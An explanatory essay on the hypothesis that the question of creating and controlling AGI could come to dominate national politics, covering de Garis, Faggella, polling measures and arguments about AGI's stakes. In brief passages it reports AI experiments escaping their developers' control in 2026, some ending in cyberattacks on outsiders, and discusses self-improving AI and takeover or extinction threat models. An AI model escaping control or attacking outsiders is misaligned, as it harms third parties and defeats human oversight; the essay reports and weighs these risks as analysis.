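# The political singularity hypothesis: could creating and controlling artificial general intelligence come to dominate national politics?

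## Where the hypothesis comes from

The political singularity hypothesis is that politics in the twenty-first century will come to centre on whether to create artificial general intelligence, on what terms, and under whose control. Hugo de Garis, an Australian AI researcher, made a version of the claim in 1989. Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research company Emerj, gave it its present name. Both meant that this question would outrank all others in politics, not just that AI would become an important issue like health care or immigration.

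Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, at least as well as they can. What "nearly all" covers is open to argument. *What Is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a 2025 memo from the Washington think tank Third Way, reports that experts do not agree on what qualifies as AGI and that the economist Tyler Cowen already counts OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The difference matters a good deal for politics because AGI mostly raises questions about which people gain and lose from it, whereas superintelligence also raises the question of whether people stay in charge.

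The word "singularity" comes from older speculation about technology. The mathematician John von Neumann, whose remark appears in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, thought that accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the idea to AI in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He expected that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. The usual mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, including research on AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research group Forethought argues that such AI could drive a century of technological progress in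 a few years, with hard-to-reverse decisions coming in quick succession.

A political singularity, by contrast, would be a change in what people fight over. It could happen before anyone builds AGI, or even if nobody ever does. The dispute about *whether* to build AGI has to happen before it is built, though disputes about terms and control can continue afterwards.

### De Garis and the dominant species

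De Garis (1989) wrote in *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article for *AI Magazine*, that the political question of the coming century would probably be "Who or what is to be the dominant species on this planet?" He expected computers to have as many artificial neurons as the brain has real ones within one human generation, and researchers to know how to use them in brainlike ways within two. He called the resulting machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect, and asked for a world conference to debate it.

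De Garis himself spent the 1990s and 2000s trying to build artificial brains, and said that the prospect both awed and frightened him. He returned to the prediction in a book, *The Artilect War*, which existed in draft by 2001 and was published in 2005, and in a 2008 conference paper with the same title. By 2008 he had dropped the "probably" and wrote that the question would dominate global politics and lead to a war that would kill billions.

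De Garis's argument in the conference paper *The Artilect War* starts from computing power. He extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, to the point where a single atom stores one bit of information, which he expected by about 2020. A handheld object would then store about 10²⁴ bits. If each atom can switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object would process about 10⁴⁰ bits a second, by his rounding. He compared this with an estimate of 10¹⁶ bits a second for the human brain, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and at most ten signals a second per connection. The handheld machine would be 10²⁴ times faster than the brain, and an asteroid-sized machine 10³⁶ times faster.

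No such memory had reached the market by the end of 2020. The comparison also concerns raw switching speed, which is different from intelligence. De Garis's colleagues had raised this objection with him. He replied in the draft of *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001) that nature already assembles molecules into intelligent, conscious beings, so it can be done, and science will sooner or later learn how. He wrote that molecular-scale robots would let neuroscientists explore the brain's circuits in detail. That work would lead to an "intelligence theory" explaining why some brains are cleverer than others, and engineers would build on it.

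AI developed by a different route. Today's leading systems are large neural networks that engineers train on enormous amounts of data, using more or less conventional chips, and the engineers did not need a finished theory of the brain first. This makes de Garis less credible as a forecaster of engineering, but it weakens his political argument much less, because that argument assumes only that machines keep getting visibly more intelligent, by whatever method.

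De Garis then had to explain why people would not simply stop, and he pointed to money and fear of rivals. Robots with artificial brains would be so useful around the house that everyone would want one, and the industry making them would become the largest in the world. The United States and China would be competing to be the leading power, and neither country's defence ministry could risk letting the other get ahead in intelligent weapons. He could imagine only a mass political movement blocking all this.

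In his account, the movement begins with millions of people buying robots that clean, teach, babysit and keep them company. Every few years they replace their robot with one that talks more fluently and understands more. Some of the more reflective owners notice that the gap between the robot's intelligence and their own shrinks with each generation. They start to ask whether machines could become as clever as people or cleverer, whether there should be a legal limit, and whether a limit would even work when armies and companies oppose it. The debate spreads from technical specialists to the general public.

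In de Garis's scenario, parties then form for and against building artilects, and a third group wants to merge with the machines. As the gap closes further, alarm turns to panic, and opponents of the machines assassinate company heads and burn robot factories. Because it will be too late to resist artilects once they exist, opponents are pushed towards striking first. De Garis got his figure of billions of dead by drawing a curve through the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars and extending it to the late twenty-first century, but three wars are weak evidence for such a projection. The hypothesis does not depend on the war, so someone can accept his account of the politics and still reject his prediction of how it ends.

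The weaker link is the earlier step from alarm to dominance. People can find something alarming for decades without politics coming to centre on it. De Garis had two reasons for thinking that this case would be different. First, the dispute would concern the survival of the species, not just of countries as in past wars, and he expected passions to rise in proportion. Second, he compared the artilect question to "Who should own capital?", which in his view dominated the global politics of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and produced the split between capitalism and communism and then the cold war. The comparison is mainly useful for showing what he meant by dominance. The ownership of capital sorted states, parties and ideologies into camps for generations, but people still argued about many other things. If that counts as dominance, an issue can dominate politics without taking up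 all of it.

He also had slight evidence that the public would divide. At the end of his talks he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe people out, and the vote usually fell between 60/40 in favor and 60/40 against. He reasoned that such an even split would make the fight bitter. But these people had chosen to attend a lecture on artilects and had just heard it, so their votes are a poor guide to what an electorate would say. The votes also don't show how much anyone cared about the question, and people can hold a firm opinion on an issue without letting it affect how they vote in an election.

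### Faggella's political singularity

The name came into use much later. In early 2024 Faggella spoke at a summit on "beneficial general intelligence" in Panama City, where Calum Chace and David Wood heard him and then invited him onto their podcast about the future. London Futurists' *The Political Singularity and a Worthy Successor, with Daniel Faggella* (2024) gives the hosts' summary of what he told them, which defines the political singularity as the time when the general public realises that "one political question has become more important than all the others". The question is whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers and, if so, under what conditions. Faggella sorts the possible answers into a grid, by the future people want and the methods they would accept.

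People can only realise what is already true, so "realises" in that definition implies both that this question now matters more than any other and that most people have noticed. The question might outweigh everything else for years while voters thought about prices and crime, or the public might become convinced that it matters most and be wrong.

Faggella also argues, in Emerj's *Substrate Monopoly*, that for the rest of the century all competition between the strongest nations or organisations, whether economic, political or military, will be about control of what he calls the computational substrate. By this he means the servers that host people's digital lives and the computers that store and run AI. He expects people to work, talk and play more and more in virtual worlds, until they spend most of their time there. Because software needs hardware, everything they value in those worlds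 will sit on physical machines, and he concludes that whoever controls those machines "effectively controls human destiny".

The contenders he considers are the companies that supply infrastructure, the developers of AGI models, the firms such as Apple and Google through which people reach the internet, governments, and international bodies. He thinks the firms closest to the user are especially well placed. Among governments, he expects only superpowers such as the United States and China to have much influence, and he can imagine a defence agency taking over an AGI developer through a contract the developer could not refuse.

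A large part of this argument has nothing to do with AGI. If people continue to live mostly offline, the servers that host virtual life lose their special value, and only the AI computers are still worth competing for. The claim about "all competition" is also very strong, since a single serious conflict between great powers over territory or fuel, for reasons unrelated to computing, would refute it. It is far easier to believe that computing power will become one of the main things great powers compete for, but this weaker claim gives less support to the idea of a single dominant question.

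Another Faggella essay, *The International Governance of AI*, repeats the claim about substrate and looks further ahead. He expects that in fifteen to forty years the struggle will move beyond economic and military advantage to "the trajectory of intelligence itself", meaning what sort of minds come after present-day humans. These could be AGI or people with technologically enhanced brains. He assumes that both technologies will become viable around 2040 to 2060 and that, because people and groups always act in their own interest, an arms race is the default. He cites de Garis's "gigadeath" as one possible outcome.

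The essay also gives a reason to doubt that the public will start paying attention to the question on its own. Faggella lists what it would take to avoid a war, and one item is making the issue known and important to citizens and leaders everywhere. People would have to do this through persuasion and organisation, and he doubts that the effort will succeed. He campaigns for the political singularity as well as forecasting it, which is a reason to be a little careful with his forecasts.

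### Three different predictions

These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one may not support another. Suppose the United States and China spend the 2030s fighting over chips and data centres while their citizens go on worrying about rent. Faggella would be close to right about substrate, but his political singularity would not have happened. Or suppose voters in a dozen democracies with no AI industry and no say in what the leading powers do come to think about little except AGI. The public in those countries would have had its moment of realisation, but the rivalry between the leading powers would continue without its involvement.

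The claims also concern politics at different levels. De Garis wrote about global politics throughout, and by 2008 he expected that there would be a world government by mid-century and that the opponents of artilects would try to seize it. Faggella's rivalry is between great powers and giant companies, and the public plays little part in it. His political singularity takes place in the minds of the public, and it would show up in national politics because nearly all voting happens inside countries. Ordinary evidence, such as opinion polls, party programmes and the agendas of legislatures, also exists at the national level.

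De Garis described a slow build-up, with alarm growing a little at every new model of robot. Faggella's definition suggests a threshold, which would be hard to date because millions of people would change their minds in different years and for different reasons. Both men were writing about superintelligence, de Garis with his trillions of trillions and Faggella with his "godlike powers". The hypothesis as people now discuss it starts lower, at AGI. That makes it easier to satisfy, since a country could become bitterly divided over machines that only match people, long before anyone knew how to build superintelligence.

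### From futurists to policy institutes

In 2008 de Garis complained that the debate was still largely confined to technologists and that philosophers hardly knew of it. Policy institutes have since taken up the subject. RAND, which has advised the US government on defence since the 1940s, has a unit devoted to it. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, the unit has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers, industry leaders and others for disruption by advanced AI. Third Way told its readers in 2025 that it was time to settle their policy positions, and Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, forecasts that the 2028 race will be the first "AI election". This activity falls far short of the question dominating politics, but there was nothing like it in 1989.

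Advances in AI largely explain the interest. Third Way cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described o3 as the first model that top scientists credit with "legitimately good and useful novel ideas". Third Way also saw a consensus forming among experts that AGI should arrive by the end of the decade, and Google DeepMind was already hiring researchers to study what comes after it. Models have since become more capable, and as of December 2026 they write software and carry out long tasks as agents with little supervision. Whether any of them counts as AGI depends on the definition, and Third Way acknowledged that AGI might never come.

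## What it means for one question to dominate politics

A question can dominate what the public thinks about, what the government works on, or what divides the parties. It often does only one or two of these. A legislature can spend months on a banking bill that few voters have heard of, and voters can worry about crime for years while the parties offer much the same policies. So anyone who forecasts that politics will centre on the creation-and-control question (whether to build AGI, on what terms, and who should control it) has to say which kind of dominance they mean.

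### Public attention

Pollsters usually measure public attention with a question that George Gallup developed in the 1930s and his company still asks Americans every month: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup 2026). People answer in their own words, and the company sorts the answers into categories. An issue's share is the percentage of people who name it. Researchers often treat that share as a sign of salience, the weight people give an issue when they think about politics or vote.

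Other pollsters offer a list. Ipsos shows people in about thirty countries a set of worries and lets them choose up to three. Lists make countries easier to compare, but pollsters who use them can miss new concerns. *Survey Questionnaire Construction* (Martin 2006) describes an experiment in which Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser tried both formats. A long cold spell raised fears of an energy shortage just as the interviews began. One in five people named food and energy shortages when they could give any answer, but only one person did so when given a list that left shortages out. A pollster whose list omits AI could likewise miss a surge of concern about it.

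The wording also affects how far ahead people look, which matters for a danger that lies mostly in the future. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, randomly gave people different versions of the question. With the traditional wording, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. When asked instead for the most serious problem the world will face in the future "if nothing is done to stop it", 25% named the environment and 10% named the economy. A low share for AI on Gallup's question therefore doesn't show how worried people are about AGI. Gallup's wording still suits the hypothesis better, because people whose politics already centred on AGI would surely think of it when asked about today's problems.

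The share of people who name an issue as the most important problem can also change for reasons that have little to do with the issue itself. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, pointed out that people name an issue when they care about it and also think it is going badly. Wlezien multiplies the two, so an issue people care deeply about scores zero if they are getting what they want. From 1973 to 2000, two indicators, the state of the American economy and how much Americans disliked Russia, accounted for about 73% of the variation in how often people named the economy, and nearly 60% for foreign affairs. A stronger economy also led people to name other problems more often, so AGI could climb the rankings because inflation had fallen, without anyone caring more about AGI. Asking about the most important "issue" instead of "problem" hardly helps, since Jennings and Wlezien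 (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, found that people give very similar answers to both.

### The government agenda

Researchers can measure a government's attention from its bills, committee hearings, speeches and budgets. The Comparative Agendas Project, a network of research teams in many countries, sorts such records into a common set of about twenty major topics, so that people can compare each topic's share between countries and decades. AI is not one of those topics, so a bill on chatbots could go under technology, one on automated weapons under defence, and one on job losses under labour. AGI could therefore take up much of a legislature's year and appear in the totals only as a small rise in several topics, until someone sorted the records again.

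The records can also conflict. A leader can easily devote half of a speech to AGI, while most of the budget goes to pensions, health care and other commitments that earlier governments made. A change in spending is good evidence that a government is serious, but the overall split of the budget is a poor guide to what ministers argue about. The case for dominance would be much stronger if hearings, bills and new spending shifted towards AGI at the same time.

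Governments sometimes concentrate on one thing. Jennings, Bevan and colleagues, in *Effects of the Core Functions of Government*, use core functions such as defence, international affairs and the economy to explain how widely governments spread their attention. Boydstun, Bevan and Thomas (2014), in *The Importance of Attention Diversity and How to Measure It*, cite that work as evidence that a war or an economic crisis narrows the agenda in almost every political system studied. If AGI narrowed the agenda only as much as an ordinary recession does, it would be hard to call the result a singularity.

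### Party conflict

Suppose two parties each win half the vote, so a guess about how a stranger voted will be right about half the time. If learning the stranger's view on AGI raises that to 90%, the AGI question comes close to deciding the vote. If accuracy rises only to 52%, the question hardly matters. Researchers can run the same test with views on tax or immigration and see which improves the guess most. They also need to check whether views on AGI still improve the guess once they know the person's other views. Even then, a strong link is only partial evidence that AGI decides votes, because some voters will have picked a party for other reasons and taken their opinion on AGI from it.

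Asking people which issues matter most to them would be simpler, but their answers may not tell us much about their votes. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, examined such questions in two American election surveys, from 1979 and 1980, and found no sign that voters judging candidates gave more weight to the issues they called important.

Political scientists often describe the choice with a model in which voters prefer the party closest to their own views. In a simple form of the version that Wlezien sets out, a voter's liking for a party is

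U = a + B × (b₁|S₁ − Q₁| + b₂|S₂ − Q₂| + …)

Here S is the voter's position on an issue, Q is the party's position, and b is the weight the voter gives that issue, with the weights adding up to one. B is negative, so voters like a party less the further it is from their own positions, and a is a constant. If AGI dominated someone's vote, its weight would be close to one. But if two parties hold the same position on AGI, the distance is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. A voter who cared only about AGI would then have no reason to choose one party over the other.

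### Why importance is separate

A question's importance is how much it affects outcomes, whether or not anyone is paying attention to it. This is distinct from all three kinds of dominance. Preparing for pandemics was very important in 2019, when few voters or parties were arguing about it. Unimportant matters can also get a lot of attention, as when a scandal fills the news for a month and changes nothing.

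Many arguments for the political singularity address only AGI's importance. If AGI could cure most diseases or end human control of the world, the decision to build it would matter more than almost any other. But someone could accept that and still expect issues like rent to decide elections. To show that AGI would dominate politics, supporters would also need to explain why voters, officials or parties would recognize its importance in time and put other concerns aside.

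### Counting the issues

A single number can summarise how concentrated attention is. The effective number of issues is

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where each p is one issue's share of all attention, as a fraction. Casal Bértoa, in *Effective Number of Parties*, uses the same formula to count the parties in a party system and credits it to a 1979 paper by Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera. If ten issues each get a tenth of the attention, N is 10. Squaring makes large shares count for more than small ones, so N falls as one issue pulls ahead.

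In a hypothetical country, eight issues have shares of 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5%. The squares of the shares add up to 0.18, so N is about 5.6. In a second hypothetical country, one issue has 80% and four others have 5% each. The squares add up to 0.65, so N is about 1.5.

The same survey answers can give very different values of N, depending on how they are grouped into issues. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lists the answers Americans gave in September 2026. They add up to 133% because people could name more than one problem, so we need to rescale them before using the formula. If we leave out people with no opinion and count each line of the table as an issue, N is about 11. Merging all the economic lines into one lowers N to about 7. With only Gallup's two broad headings, economic and non-economic, N is 1.7, nearly as low as in the country where one issue takes 80% of attention.

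When answers aren't grouped, attention looks much more scattered. *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, an analysis from Washington University in St. Louis, found that only 6.1 to 7.5% of people mentioned "inflation", the most common term. A broad definition of AI, by contrast, could make it look like a leading concern even if few people had mentioned AGI. For example, one question about the 2028 election on the prediction market Manifold counts autonomous weapons and job losses from automation as AI issues. Researchers should choose the categories before they see the answers.

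Boydstun and colleagues prefer Shannon's H, a measure from information theory. H is the sum of each share multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign changed. They tested one minus the sum of squared shares, and found that measures built on squared shares respond too little to changes when attention is already very concentrated or very spread out. N is the reciprocal of the sum of squared shares, which fixes the problem when attention is spread out but not when it is concentrated. Raising *e* to the power of H gives a count of issues comparable to N, and on this count the two invented countries score 6.5 and 2.2. N therefore makes the second country look closer to having a single issue than H does.

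Neither measure shows which issue dominates. A war could push N towards 1 even if nobody mentioned AGI, so a test of the hypothesis also needs to measure AGI's own share.

### What "wholly" would require

If politics centred wholly on one question, N would be very close to 1. Even when one issue has 95% of attention and a single rival has the other 5%, N is 1.1. It's hard to imagine a democracy staying that focused on one issue for long, because governments still have to run schools and courts, and people still get ill and lose jobs. Taken literally, the strong version of the hypothesis is probably false on all three measures.

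Weaker versions of the hypothesis would still be remarkable. One is that AGI takes more than half of public attention, or of the government's agenda, for several years. N would then be below 4. If AGI took just over half, N would be close to 4 if the rest were spread over many small issues, and close to 2 if one other issue took all the rest. Another version is that views on AGI will predict votes better than views on anything else, which is closest to de Garis's comparison with the ownership of capital. A third is that AGI will dominate for only a year or two, around a decision to build or ban it.

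The claim that AGI will become the problem Americans name most often is much weaker than the claim that politics will centre wholly on it. In September 2026 the most common answer in Gallup's poll was the government and poor leadership, which 30% of Americans named, but few people would say that American politics centred wholly on that.

### Four hard cases

A country could spend a tenth of its national income on AI while its voters talk only about prices. If the government paid for all of it, and government spending were 40% of national income, AI would take a quarter of the budget. AI would then be a major part of the government's agenda, though less than half of it, and would get almost no public attention. The spending also counts only if it has to do with creating or controlling AGI, which excludes software that reads hospital scans.

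An election over the electricity that data centres use is harder to classify. One test is to imagine aluminium smelters in their place, using the same power and raising bills by the same amount. If the campaign would be much the same, it is about electricity. If many opponents would lose interest because they object to what the data centres are for, AGI is part of the dispute. A dispute can also shift from one kind to the other through absorption, in which people come to argue about one issue as part of another. Supporters of the hypothesis might reply that who pays for the power is one of the "terms" on which a country builds AGI, but the hypothesis becomes too easy to satisfy if every local quarrel about a power line counts.

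A secret government AGI project that no party mentions could be as important as anything in the country's history, as the atomic bomb project was before August 1945. The head of government might think about little else. Yet polls, published budgets and election results would not reveal it, and historians might discover only decades later how much it had occupied the government. Faggella's version would not be true of this country, because the public would not have realised what was happening.

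Finally, suppose all of a country's parties agree on AGI policy. The legislature could spend most of its time on AGI and the public could be preoccupied with it, but a voter's view on AGI would not help predict how they vote. If people were also happy with the policy, public attention would probably fade, for the reason Wlezien gave. If a country banned AGI and nearly everyone was satisfied with the ban, for example, its politics could move on to other issues.

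### What would refute the hypothesis

Without a number and a date, almost any increase in attention to AI can look like the start of a political singularity, and any pause like a delay. De Garis wrote of the coming century, so his version cannot be proved wrong before 2100. Faggella's definition, as London Futurists reported it, requires "the general public" to realise that the question matters most, but gives no percentage. A testable claim needs a threshold, a duration, a set of countries and a deadline. For example, someone could predict that before 2040, in at least five of the ten most populous democracies, an average of more than half of respondents over two years will name the creation or control of AGI in answer to Gallup's question.

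The threshold for dominating politics has to be higher than ordinary issues reach. Metaculus' *Public perception of tech in 2030* (2024), a question on a forecasting website, asks whether at least 20% of Americans will name computers or technology as the top problem in 2030. The median forecaster gave this a 42% chance, though only eight people had answered. A second question, Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, drew 96 forecasters, who estimated 11.7% for January 2028. Both are good models of a falsifiable claim. But even 20% would only make AI a leading concern, and far more Americans have named economic problems during past slumps.

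Duration matters because single polls fluctuate. Gallup (2026) found immigration at 19% in December 2025, 10% in January and 20% in February. Someone who looked only at the last two polls could have concluded that concern was rising rapidly, when it was almost the same as in December.

Results from a single country can also mislead. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of 107 countries in which a median of 23% of adults named the economy as the most important problem, more than double the share for the next most common subjects. Americans have been more likely to name government for the past decade. If supporters of the hypothesis could choose the country after seeing the results, they would have over a hundred chances to find one that fits.

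When a forecast has a deadline, people can check it and learn from it if it fails. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey in which 421 people made predictions about AI. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's top problem by the end of 2025. The rules, which Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* repeats, used the average of Gallup's latest four months and explained how to handle a new "AI" category if Gallup added one. The result was 0.625%, well below the forecast but up from about 0.4% a year earlier, a rise of about two people in a thousand. The political singularity hypothesis implies no particular figure for 2025, so a believer could still call the rise a beginning, and a sceptic could point to the missed forecast.

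## The argument that AGI decides every other issue

The most direct argument for the political singularity is based on the stakes of AGI and has four premises. First, engineers can build AGI by 2100. Second, what happens when they do will settle most other political questions. Third, enough people will recognise this while they can still affect the result. Fourth, politics turns to whatever people believe has the highest stakes. If all four are true, someone who cares about pensions or the climate will conclude that the creation-and-control question matters more, even for those issues.

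Much of this appears in Jordan Fisher's essay *The realpolitik AI* (2025). Fisher, a programmer with a doctorate in computational fluid dynamics, expects AI to become the main source of economic and military power within a few years, and therefore "the central focus of politics". He thinks no other political cause matters unless people find a stable way to govern a society of humans and machines, because an AI-powered dictatorship would take every other choice away from them. So he asks for "a political ceasefire on every other issue" except the future of democracy in an age of AI. He looks forward to people returning to their other disagreements if democracy survives.

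A ceasefire would be hard to arrange. It would leave current laws in place, so whichever side won the last fight over abortion or taxes would keep its victory while the other side waited. Parties also already fight about defence and energy, which are both part of Fisher's own programme. He wants a modernised military, more investment in energy, more chip factories at home, and AI that helps legislatures and courts oversee the executive. His call for a ceasefire also suggests that he doesn't expect people to drop their other causes unprompted, at least not yet.

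Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute put AI first for a starker reason. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that job losses and AI-assisted bioterrorism are real problems but treat them as secondary. They also reject campaigning on those problems to lead people gently towards the larger one. They say that listeners notice when a campaigner is hiding the real worry, and that a policy against deepfakes would do almost nothing to stop anyone building superintelligence.

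### Whether anyone can build AGI this century

Some people close to the work think it could happen very soon. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, put the chance at 60% or more that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI's help with writing code, though with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

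The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote that one week earlier forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. He added that for three decades people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including improving AI.

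Sceptics think people are reading too much into such results. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided Claude for months, and argues that a real AGI wouldn't have needed him. Newport (2026) writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to create superintelligence or whether it is possible, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough.

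Both of them could be right about the systems of 2026 and the premise could still be true, because it requires only AGI rather than superintelligence, and engineers have another seventy-odd years to build it. Newport's objection is much stronger against Clark's date, or against the prediction of extinction, which depends on superintelligence.

The definition of AGI is a bigger problem for this argument than the date it arrives. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan agreed with one version of the claim that AGI is already here. He meant that present models are capable enough to transform the economy over the next couple of decades, once people have dealt with obstacles such as unreliability, regulation and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems. If that counts as AGI,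 supporters of the hypothesis no longer have to argue for their first premise, but they do have to explain why ordinary politics continued after AGI arrived.

### Whether its outcome would settle everything else

AGI could override other policies in three ways. If it caused human extinction, there would be no one left for those policies to affect. If people lost control of it, they might survive, but their votes would no longer decide health care policy or anything else. A small group that controlled AGI could also take decisions away from everyone else. And if AGI made countries enormously rich, many present constraints on policy would loosen. Governments struggle to pay for pensions partly because each worker supports more retired people than before, but they could then tax the output of machines instead. Cheap clean energy would make it easier to cut emissions, and faster research could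 produce treatments for diseases that now take up much of health budgets.

Even someone who believes all this has reason to care about ordinary policy in the meantime. Suppose a reform brings the same benefit every year for 30 years. AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and once it arrives the reform is worthless. The expected benefit is then

0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … + 0.95³⁰ ≈ 14.9

years' worth, about half of the original 30. A rent subsidy that lasts one year keeps 95% of its value. So the prospect of AGI takes much more away from sea walls and pension reform than from anything that helps people this year, and it is often the quick benefits that voters ask for.

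There are also serious doubts about whether AGI would override other policies at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. The word "normal" is slightly misleading, because they expect AI to transform society, but they object to treating it as "akin to a separate species". They present their view as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and advice on how people should treat it.

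Their prediction rests on how technologies spread. First researchers improve the models, then companies turn them into products, then some people start using the products, and finally whole organisations change how they work. Narayanan's example of the last step is the electric factory. Owners began by replacing their steam engine with an electric motor and leaving everything else where it was, which achieved little. They took about 40 years to work out that electricity could go wherever it was needed, and to rearrange factories around the assembly line. He expects AI to take decades too.

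If that's right, hospitals, insurers and regulators will each decide how to use AGI, rather than AGI settling health policy from outside, and people will argue about those decisions much as they argue about hospitals now. Narayanan points out that developing a medical treatment often requires trials that involve thousands of people and last 10 to 15 years, and a more capable AI can't do all of that on a computer.

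AI has advanced a great deal since the original essay, but Narayanan has mostly kept his view. In the July keynote he said it holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. His team had also tested models released over roughly the previous two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. He explained the difference with an AI agent that is right 70% of the time. A company can safely give the agent certain tasks if it always succeeds on the same 70%, but can hardly use it unsupervised if it has a 30% chance of failing any task.

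In September Narayanan responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its work AI now does. He wrote that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies, but that they still needed engineers and were shipping software only moderately faster. However, he thinks people could lose control if AI systems ever improve themselves in a fully closed loop, and that governments would do better to regulate that loop than to regulate superintelligence. So even a leading critic of the idea that AI is exceptional thinks one decision about its creation and control, whether to allow such a loop, could matter enormously.

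The Riemann proof came later and casts doubt on part of what he had said. In July he thought language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, with a few possible exceptions in narrow areas. But he had also expected AI to do best on tasks where people can check the answer, and a computer can check a proof. The proof also doesn't make clinical trials any shorter.

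*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the original essay, suggests that people like the theory because they want it to be true. That may explain the theory's popularity, but it isn't evidence that the theory is wrong. A better reply is that slow adoption only delays effects that depend on adoption. A superintelligence that escaped its developers' control wouldn't have to wait for hospitals to reorganise. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about whether such a system is possible and whether people could contain it. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) says the fundamental question is whether AI is normal, and for this premise it probably is.

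Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi raise a different objection in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare language models with markets and bureaucracies, which let millions of people deal with one another by reducing a complicated world to prices, categories and statistics. Every such simplification leaves something out, and some people gain from the omission. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of grain elevators could mix good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how a technical-looking system was rigged against them.

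Farrell and Shalizi expect AI to create new conflicts of this sort, and they doubt that it can dissolve the old ones. A machine needs a target to optimise, and many political arguments are about what the target should be. In the 1930s an American jobs agency, the Work Projects Administration, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping unemployed people immediately. With better calculations, officials could have worked out what they would give up with each choice, but they would still have had to decide how much a family's hunger this winter should count against a faster recovery.

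The essay is less convincing when it says it is a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. In the summer of 2026, AI companies lost control of several experiments, some of which ended in cyberattacks on outsiders. People can lose control of a system even if it has no motives of its own, and these incidents don't show that the models had any.

The point about conflicting aims is much harder to answer, and it applies well beyond bureaucracy. Two communities that claim the same holy city can both become rich and go on claiming it. People who disagree about abortion disagree about the moral status of a foetus and about a woman's right to decide what happens to her body, and getting richer would settle neither question. Better contraception or artificial wombs might change how often the question comes up, but someone would still have to decide what the law allows.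 People also argue about which language schools should teach in and who counts as a member of the nation. A very capable machine could propose a compromise in any of these disputes, but each side would have to accept the machine's authority, and someone who believes a law comes from God has no obvious reason to do so.

Extinction and loss of control would override even these disputes, because people would no longer be able to decide them, but wealth would not override them. So the premise is strongest for disasters and weakest for the futures that AI's enthusiasts hope for, and its strength depends on how likely the disasters are. A reviewer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, judged Yudkowsky and Soares's central thesis unproven, because the risk of extinction depends on open questions. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand could expect AGI to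 transform medicine and still treat abortion law as a live issue, while it would be strange for someone who thinks it is one in three to put almost anything else first.

### Whether people will notice in time

The public has to become convinced after the evidence becomes persuasive but before the decisive choices are over, and that window could be very short. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) describes how computers played the board game Go like hopeless amateurs for decades, then spent less than a year at roughly human level before surpassing the best players. De Garis expected people to watch the gap between themselves and their robots shrink over many years. If other abilities develop as Go did, people will get far less warning.

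The election schedule makes the problem worse. Suppose the window lasts 18 months and is equally likely to open at any point in the electoral calendar. Americans choose a president every 48 months, so the chance that a presidential election falls inside the window is 18 in 48, or 37.5%. In most cases the country would go through the whole window under a president whom voters had chosen for other reasons.

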